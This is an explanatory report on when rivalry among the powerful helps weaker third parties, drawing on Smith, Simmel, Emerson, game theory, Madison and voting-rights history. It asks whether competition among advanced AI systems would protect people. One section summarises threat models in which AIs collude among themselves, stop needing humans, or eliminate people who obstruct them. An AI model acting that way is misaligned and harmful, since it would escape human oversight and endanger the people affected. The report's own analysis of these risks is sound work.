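# When rivalry among the powerful benefits weaker third parties, and whether it would protect people from AI systems

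## What does it mean for a weaker party to gain from a rivalry?

Powerful actors often compete for territory, office or customers. Their competition can also affect weaker people who could never win it themselves. Sometimes it helps them. Two shops in a village usually charge less than one would, and two political parties that both need votes usually court the voters. In other cases the competition makes no difference to weaker people, or ruins them. This report calls the powerful competitors the rivals and the weaker outsider the third party.

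Adam Smith gives a classic account of a third party that gained from a rivalry in Book III of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), where he explains why the towns of Europe became free so much earlier than the countryside. After the fall of Rome, he wrote, townspeople were mostly tradesmen and mechanics who were servile or nearly so. He inferred this from their charters, in which kings granted them privileges such as marrying off their daughters without a lord's consent or leaving their goods to their own children. They would not have needed these grants if they had already had those rights.

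The freedom of the burghers, or townspeople, began as a tax arrangement. Kings and lords charged travelling traders for crossing a manor or a bridge and for putting up a stall at a fair, and they sold exemptions for a yearly poll tax. Kings commonly rented out the right to collect this revenue, and in time the burghers had enough credit to rent it themselves. They jointly owed the king a fixed sum, and his officers stayed away. The lease probably ran for a limited number of years at first, but it later became perpetual, at a rent the king could never raise. With the perpetual lease, towns usually got their own magistrates and council, and the right to make bye-laws, build walls and drill their inhabitants to defend them.

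Smith thought this extraordinary. Kings all over Europe had given up a part of their revenue that was likely to grow by itself, and had set up something like independent republics inside their own kingdoms. Smith found the reason in the quarrel between the kings and the great lords. No king of the time could protect weaker subjects throughout his territory from the lords, who despised the burghers and plundered them at every chance. The king perhaps despised the burghers too, but he feared the lords and had no reason to fear the burghers. They were "the enemies of his enemies", so he had an interest in making them hard to conquer, with walls and a militia. The fixed rent made them better allies, because they no longer had to expect the king to demand more the next year.

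If this is right, the kings who had the most trouble with their barons should have been the most generous to their towns, and Smith thought they were. King John of England was a great benefactor of his towns. In France, where Philip I had lost all authority over his barons, his son Louis the Fat asked the bishops how to restrain them. They advised him to give the towns magistrates and councils, and to have the townsmen march out as a militia when he needed help. Smith chose these few cases himself, and a king at odds with his barons might have favoured towns for other reasons, such as a shortage of money. The fixed rent is some evidence against the money explanation, since a king who only wanted money would have kept the power to ask for more.

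### Gained, ignored, harmed

The rivalry between kings and lords helped the towns, but it mostly did not help the people who worked the land around them, although they lived under the same rulers. Smith wrote that while the cities had order and good government, country people faced "every sort of violence" and settled for bare subsistence because anything more would tempt their oppressors. The rivalry did give them one way to gain. Because the law was meant to weaken the lords, a runaway who hid in a town for a year was free for ever, but he had to leave the countryside to get that freedom.

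The same chapter uses the Crusades as an example of harm. Venice, Genoa and Pisa carried the armies and always sold them provisions, which made the cities rich. Smith reckoned that the wars must have set back most of the rest of Europe through wasted goods and lost lives, though he inferred this and did not measure it. If he was right, the wars enriched the ports whose ships the armies needed and impoverished places they did not need for transport.

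Whether a weaker party gains also depends on the comparison. Suppose that two armies occupy neighbouring valleys, and that a village between them pays light taxes because each army fears driving it to the other. The village is better off than it would be under one army, but it may still be poorer than before any army arrived. The second comparison uses the village's baseline, which is how well off it would be if it had never dealt with the armies.

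A weaker party can get better terms because of a rivalry and still do badly overall. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, a game-theoretic paper on people and AI, Mohseni (2026) points out that bargaining protects each side only down to its disagreement point, meaning what it would be left with if the talks failed. When the stronger side can do damage, the weaker side's disagreement point may be below its baseline, which is how well off it would be if the two had never met. A peaceful agreement that both sides accept can then still leave the weaker side below that baseline.

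### Simmel's third who benefits

The German sociologist Georg Simmel gave this pattern its usual name, *tertius gaudens*, "the third who benefits." *The Number of Members as Determining the Sociological Form of the Group* (Simmel 1902, *American Journal of Sociology*, vol. 8) examines what changes when a relationship of two becomes a relationship of three. The third person can mediate between the other two, stir up conflict between them in order to rule both (divide and rule), or profit from a quarrel that already exists, as the *tertius gaudens* does.

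A third party can benefit when two rivals hold each other in check, because it can then take something that one of them would otherwise have contested. Neither rival has to want anything from the third party or even think about it. Simmel spent little time on this version because the three parties hardly interact in it.

He was more interested in bidding, where both rivals seek the third party's favour. They may already be enemies looking for help, as Smith's king was against his lords, or they may become enemies because they want the same favour, as sellers competing for a buyer do. The difference matters to the third party because a buyer's choice ends the contest, at least for that purchase, while an ally's choice can start a war that involves the ally.

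Simmel's broadest example of bidding is the buying public under free competition. A buyer is almost independent of any single seller, who has to guess even the wishes the buyer has not voiced. But the buyer depends completely on the sellers as a group, and if they formed a coalition, the relationship would reverse at once. More generally, the third party loses its advantage when the two rivals unite.

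Simmel argued that the third party's own size hardly matters, because it needs only enough strength to tip the balance between the rivals. How much it needs depends on how evenly they are matched. In a parliament of 100 seats, for example, two big parties might hold 49 and 48 and a small one 3. Either big party needs the small one for a majority, so the small one can set hard conditions. If eleven seats move from the second party to the first, the two hold 37 and 60. The first party then has a majority on its own, and the small party's three seats no longer give it any leverage.

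Even while the rivalry lasts, the third party must be able to make its favour conditional in order to gain. Simmel gives the example of a woman with two admirers who cannot bargain with her favour as a buyer can, because it depends on feelings she does not choose. The third party can also be stronger than the rivals and gain from competition between them. When two trades quarrel over who may do a job, for example, their employer can threaten each with hiring the other.

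Simmel also said that a party may help outsiders merely to annoy its opponent, a motive he thought petty. He said English labour protection laws began partly in the Tories' spite against Liberal manufacturers. If so, workers gained from the rivalry, and to the extent that spite was the motive, the help was not in return for anything.

### Emerson's definition of dependence

Rivals bid for a third party because it has something they want. Sixty years after Simmel, the American sociologist Richard Emerson made this idea precise in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). He objected that "X has power" is empty unless we say over whom, since the same person may dominate one neighbour and obey another. Power therefore belongs to a relationship, and Emerson held that one side's power lies in the other's dependence on it.

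Emerson defined A's dependence on B as greater the more A cares about goals that B can help or hinder, and smaller the more easily A can reach those goals elsewhere, taking into account what A would have to give up to do so. He specified only the direction of each effect and did not claim to know how the two combine. He defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and set it equal to B's dependence on A.

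Emerson's example is two children who have only each other to play with and who take turns. A third child moves into the neighbourhood and befriends A but not B. B is as good a playmate as before, but A needs B less because A now has an alternative. Emerson predicted that B would gradually agree to A's proposals more often.

The example also works in reverse. If B finds a second playmate of his own, he depends less on A. In the same way, a rival to the powerful can give the weak party an outside option, which is whatever it can get by turning to someone else or walking away. Rivalry may also make the powerful want the weak party's help more, as when trouble with his barons made a king want the help of towns. Neither effect helps the weak party much if the powerful wanted nothing from it to begin with.

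Emerson listed four ways in which a weak party can regain some power. It can stop wanting what the strong party offers, or find it elsewhere. It can make the strong party want the relationship more, for instance by conferring status. Or it can combine with other weak parties, so that the strong party has nowhere else to go. Emerson's historical example of combining was organised labour. Smith's burghers also combined, because individually they were defenceless and only a league of mutual defence made them worth a king's friendship.

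Emerson's scheme fits the country people less easily. A medieval lord surely needed the labour of the people on his land, which by Emerson's equation should have given them power over him. They remained unfree because the lord could compel much of the work he needed and so did not have to bid for it. Dependence therefore differs from leverage, which is what a weak party can actually withhold from a stronger one or inflict on it. Mohseni counts two sources of leverage, the other side's need and the losses one can impose on it. The towns had both, since the king wanted their militia and their walls made them hard for the lords to attack.

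### The thesis, and why people raise it about AI

All this suggests that rivalry among the powerful helps a weaker third party when the rivals depend on that party, and otherwise does nothing for it or harms it. But the lord's unfree tenants suggest that being needed may not be enough. Simmel's stalemates and spiteful favours suggest that it may not always be necessary either, though gains of that kind last only until the stalemate breaks or the rivals stop trying to spite each other. The best evidence would come from cases where the rivalry continues while the dependence grows or fades, because they would show whether the treatment of the weaker party follows the rivalry or the dependence.

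The thesis matters for AI because people will be the weaker party if AI systems become far more capable than they are. People may then be unable to keep a powerful system in check by themselves, and one hope is that other AI systems could do it for them. The science-fiction writer David Brin, in *Reason* magazine (2024), proposed getting AI systems to compete and to point out each other's faults, including faults that people would miss. He compared this to how people already set lawyers against each other. In his column *Ah, the Unabomber*, he credited the same kind of competition with the escape from feudalism and cited Adam Smith.

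Brin would reward AI systems that accept a separate, accountable identity, and he suggested electricity and memory space as rewards. In the terms used above, his plan is a bidding story, so it works only if AI systems depend on people for something they want.

Other versions of the hope that rivalry among AIs would protect people assume less. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) suggests that rivalry could paralyse AIs. An AI might deal with its rivals before it attacked people, and one AI's attempt to exterminate humanity would probably fail because others stood in the way. The paper concludes that competition among many AIs is probably safer than rule by one. Even so, in the later stages of its worst case, the AIs no longer need people and eliminate any who obstruct them. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) also tentatively favours several AIs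 with different goals over one dominant system, but warns that cooperation among them could be catastrophic.

The writer Ramez Naam makes a similar-sounding argument with a different structure in *Two AI Futures to Choose From*. He contrasts a world with one supreme AI with a "plural" world in which almost everyone has access to powerful systems. Safety in the plural world comes from the checks that these people and systems place on one another. People there take part in the contest using their own systems, rather than watching it as outsiders, so the argument depends on whether they stay in control of those systems.

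Doubters question whether AIs would need people. The Foresight Institute book *Gaming the Future* expresses the hope that a variety of AIs would reproduce the checks and balances of the US constitution. Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) replies that the AIs might keep such checks among themselves and still act towards people as an unchecked government. Medieval villagers lived under a similar arrangement. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that negotiation between human groups, and cooperation between species, generally works because both sides get enough out of it. It suggests invasive species as a better analogy for AI, because developers design these systems to do what people do now. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo said in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that "whoever controls all the AIs does not need humans."

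In Mohseni's model, competition among AI systems to work with people raises the share of resources that people receive, but only up to a ceiling equal to the fraction of the AI's output that would be lost without human cooperation. As that fraction falls towards zero, so does the ceiling, however many AI systems are competing. Mohseni assumes, rather than derives, that the fraction will fall as AI grows more capable.

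## Why would rivals pay a weak party, and how much?

Two landowners each own a field that yields a crop worth 100 if one worker tends it, and nothing if nobody does. Only one worker lives nearby. The worker owns no land and has no other way to earn, so working for a wage of 0 would leave them no better off than staying home.

Suppose landowner A offers a wage of 40 and expects to keep 60. Landowner B then has an idle field, so B gains by offering 45 and keeping 55. Now A has the idle field and offers 50. The landowner without a worker gains by offering a little more until the wage reaches 100. The worker then gets the whole crop, even though the landowners own all the land.

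### The core

Game theorists can check this result using the core. A way of dividing what people produce together is in the core if no group could break away, produce on its own and give all its members more. Shapley and Shubik (1963), in *Concepts and Theories of Pure Competition*, treated the core as the outcome when people are free to communicate, negotiate and collude.

The worker and A can produce 100 without B, so together they must receive at least 100, or they would break away. All three together can also produce only 100, because there is only one worker, so B gets 0. The same reasoning about the worker and B leaves A with 0. The only division in the core therefore gives the worker all 100.

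Lloyd Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, showed the general pattern with a market in gloves. Some people own one right glove each and others own one left glove each. A pair sells for a dollar, and an odd glove is worthless. If there is one left glove and two right gloves, the owner of the left glove is in the worker's position and gets the whole dollar. Shapley (1958), in *The Solutions of a Symmetric Market Game*, had already proved for the same kind of market that the scarcer side takes everything in the core whenever the numbers are unequal, even with 100 left gloves and 101 right gloves. If the numbers are equal, the core allows any price from nothing to a dollar.

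In real markets, a single glove rarely changes the outcome so sharply. Shapley's "value of the game" gives a less extreme split. Each person receives the average amount that their arrival adds when people arrive in random order. In the landowner example, the worker adds nothing by arriving first, because there is no field yet, and adds 100 by arriving second or third. The average is about 67, which leaves about 17 for each landowner. The worker's 100 therefore depends on the landowners bidding without any restraint, and in practice they might keep something.

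### If the landowners act as one

Suppose the landowners agree to hire together and share the profit. Such agreements can break down, but while this one lasts, the worker faces a single employer. One worker and one employer are like one left glove and one right glove, so the core no longer determines the wage and includes any wage from 0 to 100.

In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for choosing among such deals. It starts from each side's disagreement point, which is what that side has if the talks fail, and picks the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over those points. Nash showed that no other rule meets a short list of requirements, including that the deal wastes nothing and that two sides in identical positions get the same. When the sides are bargaining over money and each values every extra unit equally, each side gets its disagreement point plus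 half of whatever the deal adds.

Without a deal, the worker and the united landowners both get 0. If the worker's wage is w, the product of their gains is w × (100 − w). This is 2,400 at a wage of 40 or 60 and peaks at 2,500 when the wage is 50. So the worker loses half the crop when the landowners combine, despite being as necessary as before.

An even split assumes that the two sides bargain equally well. Landowners with full granaries can usually wait longer than a hungry worker, so the worker may get less than 50.

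The landowners get 50 by colluding here but nothing in the core, even though collusion is free there, because the core counts only what a group can produce by itself. Two landowners without a worker produce nothing, but by combining they can stop the worker from producing anything either. Shapley's value gives them some credit for this. Rosenmüller and Sudhölter, who studied cartels in markets like the one for gloves, also attributed the profits of the more numerous side to its preventive power.

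### If the rivals have an alternative

If the two competing landowners each get a machine that makes a field yield 90 without a worker, hiring the worker still raises the crop to 100, but a landowner now gains only 10 by doing so. The bidding therefore stops at a wage of 10, although neither the worker's skill nor the rivalry has changed. If the landowners combine, they and the worker have only that gain of 10 to bargain over, and an even split gives the worker 5.

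These numbers illustrate the ceiling on people's share in Mohseni's model, which here would be a tenth of the output.

A machine on one farm can also weaken the worker's bargaining position with the other. If only A has a machine, B would still pay up to 100 to avoid an idle field. But A will never offer more than 10, so B needs to offer only slightly more than that. The core now allows any wage from 10 to 100. If B and the worker split the gain evenly, with A's 10 as the worker's fallback, the wage is 55. The worker is therefore assured of a high wage only if a second bidder would pay nearly as much as the first.

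### If there are too many workers

Now remove the machines and suppose that three workers want the two jobs. Each landowner employs one worker at a wage of 100, and the third worker has nothing. That worker gains by offering to work for 90. The worker who loses the job then offers to work for 80, and the undercutting continues until the wage is 0. Without having to agree on anything, the landowners keep the whole 200 that the two fields produce, although the fields would yield nothing without workers.

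Under the Shapley value, the three workers would still get about 23 each and the landowners 65 each, so the larger side has some bargaining power. He also described how the larger side can get more when it has just one member too many: two of its members withdraw. If two workers stay at home, both landowners must bid for the only one left, who gets 100 and can share it with the others, leaving each worker with about 33 instead of 0. But one of the two fields stands idle, so half the crop is lost, and the plan works only if neither absent worker comes back to undercut the third.

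Being needed as a group is therefore different from being needed individually. Shapley's example of a landlord and landless peasants shows this. Suppose a field yields 100 with one peasant, 160 with two and 180 with three. Under pure competition, each peasant gets what the third one adds, which is 20. The peasants get 60 in total and the landlord keeps 120, although the field would yield nothing without them. If the peasants bargained as a group and got half the crop, they would get 30 each.

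### If the strong party can punish refusal

In every case so far, the worst that could happen to the worker was to go home with nothing. Suppose instead that the united landowners can punish a worker who refuses their offer, for example by burning down the worker's house. Let p be the worker's loss, and assume the punishment costs the landowners nothing.

If the talks fail, the worker now ends up at −p and the landowners at 0. A deal is worth 100 to them jointly, so compared with failure it adds 100 + p. The worker gets half of that on top of −p:

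−p + (100 + p)/2 = (100 − p)/2

With no threat, the worker gets 50. If p is 30, the worker gets 35 and the landowners get 65. If p is 120, the landowners get 110 and the worker gets −10, which means the worker tends the field, hands over the whole crop and pays another 10.

The worker would still accept, because −10 is better than −120. This is a gain of 110 measured from the disagreement point, but the worker's baseline is 0, so the deal leaves the worker worse off than if the landowners had never come along. The two measures were the same in the earlier cases, because the worker simply went home if negotiations failed. As Mohseni pointed out, they differ once one side can make failure worse for the other than never having met.

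The formula assumes that punishing the worker costs the landowners nothing. If carrying out the threat costs them c, their disagreement point falls to −c, and the worker gets (100 − p + c)/2. With p at 120 and c at 40, the worker gets 10 instead of −10. A costly threat is also harder to believe, because the landowners may not want to carry it out if the worker refuses. Shapley had the same reservation about his own method, which in its basic form works only if threats cost the people who make them almost nothing.

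Rivalry does not always help against threats. Suppose the landowners compete again, and each punishes the worker for choosing the other. Bidding raises the wage to 100, but the losing landowner inflicts a loss of p, which leaves the worker with 100 − p. If p is 30, the worker has 70, twice the 35 that united landowners would have left. If p is 120, the worker has −20, which is worse than the −10 under united landowners, who would not have punished a worker who obeyed. Competition would restore the worker's position only if the winning landowner could also protect the worker, as the kings' grants of walls and militias helped protect the towns.

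### What the weak party needs

The worker gets a large share of the crop only if four things are true:

1. The rivals need the worker at the margin. What counts is how much they would lose if this worker left and everyone and everything else stayed.
2. The worker can withhold the work, because refusing is not so painful that bad terms look better.
3. Nobody else can undercut the worker by offering the same for less.
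4. At least two rivals want the worker and do not combine.

The four failures harm the worker to different degrees. If the rivals combine, the worker still gets half of what the work adds. If the rivals find a good substitute, or other workers can undercut the worker, pay falls towards zero. Only the inability to refuse can by itself push the worker below the baseline, and it can do so even when the rivals badly need the work, as medieval lords did.

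The worker's remedies also differ. Workers can deal with undercutting by forming a union, which is one of the ways of regaining power that Emerson listed. They can do little about a machine that does nearly all their work, because a union can withhold only the last 10. Even when all four conditions are met, the rivals pay only for what they need, so a neighbour who is too old to work gets nothing from the bidding unless the worker shares the wage.

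### An exception: the three-way duel

A weak party can sometimes gain from a rivalry without supplying anything. The best-known example is a duel among three people, which game theorists call a truel. Futility Closet (2010), a website of curiosities, published a version from David Silverman's puzzle book *Your Move* (1971). Red hits a target one time in three, Black two times in three, and Gray always. They take turns in that order, with unlimited bullets, until one survives. Red's best first move is to fire into the air.

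Gray would rather end up facing Red than Black, so Gray will shoot Black at the first opportunity. Black knows this and has to shoot at Gray first. Neither has any reason to shoot at Red while the other is alive. Red misses on purpose, lets them fight, and then gets the first shot at whoever is left.

The calculation needs the odds in an ordinary duel, which Ferguson's *Choice of Weapons for the Truel* gives. If the first shooter hits with probability x and the opponent with probability y, the first shooter wins with probability x/(x + y − xy). When Red shoots first against Black, Red's chance of winning is (1/3)/(7/9), or 3/7.

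After Red's deliberate miss, there are two possibilities:

- Black hits Gray, with probability 2/3. Red then shoots first against Black and wins with probability 3/7. This contributes 2/3 × 3/7 = 18/63.
- Black misses, with probability 1/3. Gray kills Black, and Red has a single shot at Gray before Gray fires back. This contributes 1/3 × 1/3 = 7/63.

Red's chance of survival is therefore 25/63, or about 40 percent. Black survives by hitting Gray and then beating Red, with probability 2/3 × 4/7 = 24/63. Gray, the best shot, has the lowest chance of survival, 1/3 × 2/3 = 14/63, because Gray survives only if Black misses and then Red misses.

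Aiming at someone would be worse for Red. If Red shot at Gray and hit, Black would shoot next, and Red would win that duel only one time in seven. If Red missed, the game would go on as before, so Red's overall chance of winning would be 59/189, or 31 percent. If Red shot at Black and hit, Gray would kill Red at once. Red could then win only after a miss, which makes the overall chance 50/189, or 26 percent.

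The result depends on how accurate each shooter is. Suppose that Red hits one time in ten and Black two times in ten, while Gray still never misses. Red then does better to help Black by shooting at Gray, which gives Red about a 16 percent chance of survival, compared with 15 percent for missing on purpose. Gray wins about 65 percent of the time. A weak party profits from a fight between the strong only if either of them could win, as Simmel also thought.

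The order of shooting matters too. Ferguson describes a version by the economist Martin Shubik in which chance decides who shoots next. With hit rates of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the weakest still has the best chance of surviving, at 37 percent against 33 and 30. But with Silverman's hit rates of 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the chances are 7/24 for Red, 8/24 for Black and 9/24 for Gray, so Red, the weakest, is the least likely to survive.

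The duel also assumes that Black and Gray don't make a pact. If they could bind themselves to shoot at Red until Red was dead, Red's best reply would be to shoot at Gray, and Red would survive only one time in 21. Black's chance of surviving would rise from 38 to 43 percent and Gray's from 22 to 52, so both would want the pact. But neither could trust it, because once Red had missed, Black would do better to break it and shoot at Gray.

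Bossert, Brams and Kilgour (2000), in *Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Truels*, found a similar gap in duels among three perfect shots, who each want first to survive and then to have few opponents left. All three holding their fire is never an equilibrium, because at least one of them would always gain by shooting. But when they all shoot simultaneously, a truce in which everyone lives is stable if something can enforce it. So Red is safe in the original puzzle because the others can't make binding promises.

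Even in the original puzzle, whether Red gains from having two opponents depends on the comparison. If Red shoots first, Red would survive a duel with Gray alone 1/3 of the time and a duel with Black alone 3/7 of the time. Against both opponents, Red survives 25/63 of the time, which is better than facing Gray alone and slightly worse than facing Black alone. Red's baseline, however, is not being in a duel at all.

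In the puzzle, a shot can hit only its target. Suppose instead that each shot Black and Gray fire at each other also has a one in four chance of killing Red. Red's chance of survival falls from 40 percent to 31/112, or about 28 percent, and Black becomes the clear favourite at 45 percent. Staying out of the fight does not protect Red, because a stray shot can kill anyone nearby.

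## Why do checks and balances protect voters, and what do people without votes get?

James Madison, one of the main drafters of the US Constitution, wrote the best-known defence of the idea that rivalry among the powerful can protect everyone else. It appears in *Federalist 51*, one of the Federalist papers, newspaper essays published in 1787 and 1788 to urge New York to ratify the Constitution. Madison asked how to stop one department of government from taking over the powers of the others. He thought written limits would fail, so each department needed the means to defend itself and a motive to use them.

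Madison wanted officials to be able to defend their own departments with powers such as the president's veto. Ambition would motivate them, because an official who enjoys the importance of an office will resist anyone who tries to shrink it. For this to work, the members of one department should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of another or in setting their pay. Madison expected the legislature to be the strongest department in any republic, so he wanted to split it into two houses elected by different methods. The state and federal governments would also keep watch on each other.

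This scheme doesn't require officials to care about the public, but it doesn't make them serve the public either. A president and a senate could guard their powers from each other and both treat the people badly. Madison relied on elections to prevent that. He called dependence on the people "the primary control on the government" and considered rivalry among offices an extra precaution. He did not explain how the two fit together. Presumably elections make officials depend on the public, and rival offices make it hard for any one official to escape that dependence, for instance by cancelling the next election.

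Elections also have a weakness, which Madison had discussed a few months earlier in *The Federalist 10*. He worried about factions, groups of citizens whose shared passion or interest sets them against other people's rights or the good of the community. Voters can defeat a minority faction, but elections help a majority faction get its way. Debtors who outnumber creditors, for example, can vote to cancel their debts. Madison's remedy was a large country, with so many different interests that any majority has to be a coalition of several. He thought such a coalition would find it hard to agree on a plan to violate other people's rights, or to act together if it did agree.

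That remedy protects groups that could belong to some majority. It did nothing for the roughly 700,000 enslaved people in the United States in 1790, more than a sixth of the population, because they could not vote, so no coalition of free citizens needed their support. The slave states did need them to gain seats in the House of Representatives, because the Constitution counted three-fifths of enslaved people when allotting seats. But enslaved people could not withhold themselves from the count, so it gave them no leverage.

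### Parties instead of branches

Madison assumed that politicians would be loyal to their offices. In 2006 two law professors, Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes, argued in the *Harvard Law Review* that politicians are mostly loyal to their parties. According to NYU Law's *A Theory of Government Reenvisioned*, they argue that government is driven by competition between parties rather than between the executive, the legislature and the courts. A senator from the president's party will probably lose votes if the president fails, so Congress checks a president of the other party and tends to help one of its own.

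The Constitutionalist's *Separation of Powers?* (2021), an essay on a website about constitutional politics, describes members of Congress who invoke constitutional limits only when the other party holds the White House. It treats this as a breakdown of Madison's system, since members ought to defend the powers of Congress against any president. The breakdown matters more as the parties move apart. Pildes wrote in *Why the Center Does Not Hold* (2010) that conflict between the two main American parties had not been so intense since the late nineteenth century.

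If Levinson and Pildes are right, the checks between branches weaken whenever one party controls all the elected ones. Voters still have some protection then, because the losing party wants to win them back. A party that stops attracting votes loses office, whereas a court and a president can quarrel for years without either needing anything from the public. But the same reasoning implies that people who can't vote have little to offer either party. Several countries have changed who can vote in ways that let researchers test this.

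### What Black Southerners lost with the vote

Black men in the American South gained the vote after the Civil War, but most had lost it by the early twentieth century. They regained it, along with Black women, after 1965. National parties competed throughout, so this history helps separate the effects of party rivalry from those of having a vote.

While federal troops occupied the defeated South, Black men voted in great numbers. As late as 1876, about three-quarters of those eligible turned out in Louisiana and South Carolina. In 1868, 74 of South Carolina's 128 legislators were Black. Republican officials levied property taxes to pay for public schools, partly because they expected educated Black citizens to vote Republican. *Was Freedom Road a Dead End* (2025) uses the locations of troops and Freedmen's Bureau offices (the Bureau was the federal agency for former slaves) to identify where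 the government enforced civil rights most firmly. Black people made greater social and economic advances in those places, and the advances lasted at least into the early twentieth century, although they were weaker in the cotton-plantation zones.

Black voters in the South had leverage only while someone protected them from punishment for voting. When federal troops left in the 1870s, the Ku Klux Klan and similar groups used violence to keep Black voters from the polls, and the Democrats, then the party of the white Southern elite, regained power. Some competition survived. In the 1880s, independents and Republicans took between a third and a half of the vote for governor in Southern states, and Democrats still had to hand out favours and public services to win Black votes. Federal prosecutors also kept bringing election cases.

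Any white politician who wanted to beat the Democratic leaders could now seek Black votes. The leaders could have offered Black voters more than these challengers did, but instead they took the votes away. Eleven Southern states passed legal restrictions on voting between 1870 and 1910. A poll tax required voters to pay a fee, often six to nine months before the election, and some states also charged for every earlier year of residence. A literacy test required them to read or write out part of a constitution. In the landowner example, a landowner who feared being outbid could only raise the wage, but these politicians could keep Black citizens from voting for a challenger.

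The Republicans had reason to defend voters who supported them so heavily, and in 1890 they proposed federal supervision of elections. The Democrats blocked the bill and in 1894 repealed the older enforcement laws. Republicans, preoccupied with the Northern economy and foreign policy, let them do it. They had already won the presidency in 1880 and 1888 without carrying any state of the former Confederacy.

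Naidu (2012), in *Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South*, measured the effects of the restrictions by comparing neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a state border between 1870 and 1920. Such counties usually had similar soil, crops and attitudes, but one might be in a state that had just passed a poll tax while the other was not. A simple comparison between states would have mixed the effect of the laws with differences in farming, wages or racism.

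Poll taxes and literacy tests each lowered turnout by 8 to 22 percent, depending on the office, with the largest drop in governors' races. The number of teachers per child fell by 10 to 23 percent in Black schools but did not change significantly in white schools. So the parties' rivalry did not protect the schools of people who no longer voted, even where white children in the same county kept their teachers.

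Naidu also found that farm values rose by about 3.5 percent per acre although farm output hardly changed, which suggests that landowners gained through lower costs such as taxes. Using an economic model, he estimated that landowners gained 12 percent and Black workers lost at least 15 percent of their annual income. Poor whites seem to have gained little.

To check that something else about state borders did not cause the results, Naidu paired the border counties with neighbours in the same state, which had the same laws, and found no effect. But the sample covers only 12 states, and states that restricted voting could have passed other harmful laws at about the same time. When he accounted for the secret ballot and property requirements for voting, the effect on Black schools shrank and narrowly missed statistical significance, even by a loose standard.

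Landowners needed the labour of Black Southerners who could not vote, and many of these workers could leave. In 1910 North Carolina's school superintendent warned that continual talk of cutting Black schools further would drive workers out of the state. In Lowndes County, Alabama, about a hundred Black farmers reportedly stayed because the schools were good. The economic historian Robert Margo found that the threat of leaving secured some schooling for people who could not vote. But Black schools still got worse, and in Naidu's border counties the Black population fell by about 4 percent after a voting restriction. The threat of leaving gave families less leverage than voting, perhaps because they had to give up their homes to carry it out.

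Jones and Walsh (2024) list other consequences that researchers have traced to the lost vote, including the Democrats' long dominance in the South and the scarcity of civil rights protection there for much of the twentieth century.

### What the Voting Rights Act changed

The Voting Rights Act of 1965 banned literacy tests in the South. Seven states still had them, and local officials used them against Black applicants regardless of education. White registrars without a high school diploma had declared Black college graduates illiterate. According to NBER's *Valuing the Vote* (2012), fewer than 8 percent of Black adults in Mississippi could vote shortly before the Act, but by 1967 more than half of Black adults had registered in every Southern state.

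Cascio and Washington (2012), in *Valuing the Vote*, asked whether counties that gained voters also gained state money. They used transfers from state governments to local ones, which paid mostly for schools and which governors and legislators divided among counties. If these politicians were responding to new voters, they should have moved money towards counties with more Black residents, mainly in the seven states where the Act had removed a literacy test. The other four Southern states served as a comparison, because civil rights activism and school desegregation could have moved money towards Black areas there too.

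Between 1957 and 1982, for every extra ten percentage points of Black population, a county in a literacy-test state gained about 5 percent more in transfers per person than expected from the comparison states. For the average county, the extra gain was 12.4 percent. Salon's *How the prison industrial complex is corrupting American elections* (2015) gives 16.4 percent, the figure from the 2013 version of the study. The two sets of states had similar trends before 1965, and turnout rose in the same counties that got the money. Black teenagers there were also more likely to stay in school.

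White politicians moved the money. No Southern state had a Black governor in those years, and Black legislators were few, so the election of Black politicians who cared about the recipients is unlikely to explain their gains. Some of the white politicians had fought against Black voting. George Wallace promised segregation for ever when he became governor of Alabama in 1963. By the early 1970s he was courting Black voters and telling a mixed audience of mayors that all God's children were equal. It is hard to know whether he had changed his mind, but he wanted Black votes, which gave him a reason to sound as if he had.

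Cascio and Washington's estimate depends on weighting counties by population. Without the weights, the effect is smaller and statistically insignificant. The weighting is sensible because people, rather than counties, cast votes, but it means that populous counties account for much of the result.

New voters can also provoke a backlash from other voters. *Black Empowerment and White Mobilization* (Bernini, Facchini and colleagues, 2025) found that the Act raised white registration as well, mostly in counties where Black voters threatened white control. For a time, those counties gave more support to racially conservative candidates, and local spending that mattered to Black residents, such as spending on public jobs, grew more slowly. State money could therefore flow towards Black areas while some local politicians held back local spending.

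### Women's votes and Brazil's voting machines

The same pattern appears where sex, rather than race, determined who could vote. US states gave women the vote at different times, starting in the West in 1869, until the whole country did so in 1920. Miller's *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (2008) compares outcomes before and after each state changed its law. Legislators' voting records shifted at once, and local spending on public health jumped. Scientists had recently learned how bacteria spread disease, and much of the money paid for door-to-door hygiene campaigns. Child mortality fell by 8 to 15 percent, a drop of about 20,000 deaths a year nationwide.

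The children had no votes, but they gained because politicians expected women to care about them. A group with nothing to offer politicians did well when people with votes took its side. Some of the fall in deaths might have come anyway, because women's organizations had been running hygiene campaigns before women could vote. Miller's main answer is that the changes closely followed the suffrage laws in states that passed them decades apart.

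Politicians began catering to women after the reform and spent more on maternity care and education, but as Morgan-Collins (2018) notes, they later reversed some of this. Congress passed a programme of maternal and infant care in 1921, the year after women won the vote nationally, and let it lapse in 1929. Historians often explain this by saying that politicians had feared women would vote as a bloc and then found that they did not. If so, politicians had been responding to the electoral threat they thought women posed.

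Millions of Brazilians gained a working vote because voting machines replaced paper ballots. Until 1994, voters had to write a candidate's name or number on the ballot, although 23 percent of adults could not read or write a simple note. Officials had to throw away many blank or faulty ballots. In 1998, a voter in São Paulo chose from 1,265 candidates for the state legislature alone. The government introduced the machines mainly to count votes faster, but they also showed the candidate's photograph and warned voters who entered a wrong number.

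In 1998, a shortage of voting machines meant that only municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters got them. Fujiwara (2015), in *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health*, compared places just above and just below that cutoff, which should otherwise have been much alike. Those with machines had fewer wasted votes in the state legislature elections, by more than a tenth of turnout. The effect was larger where more people were illiterate, and left-wing parties gained votes.

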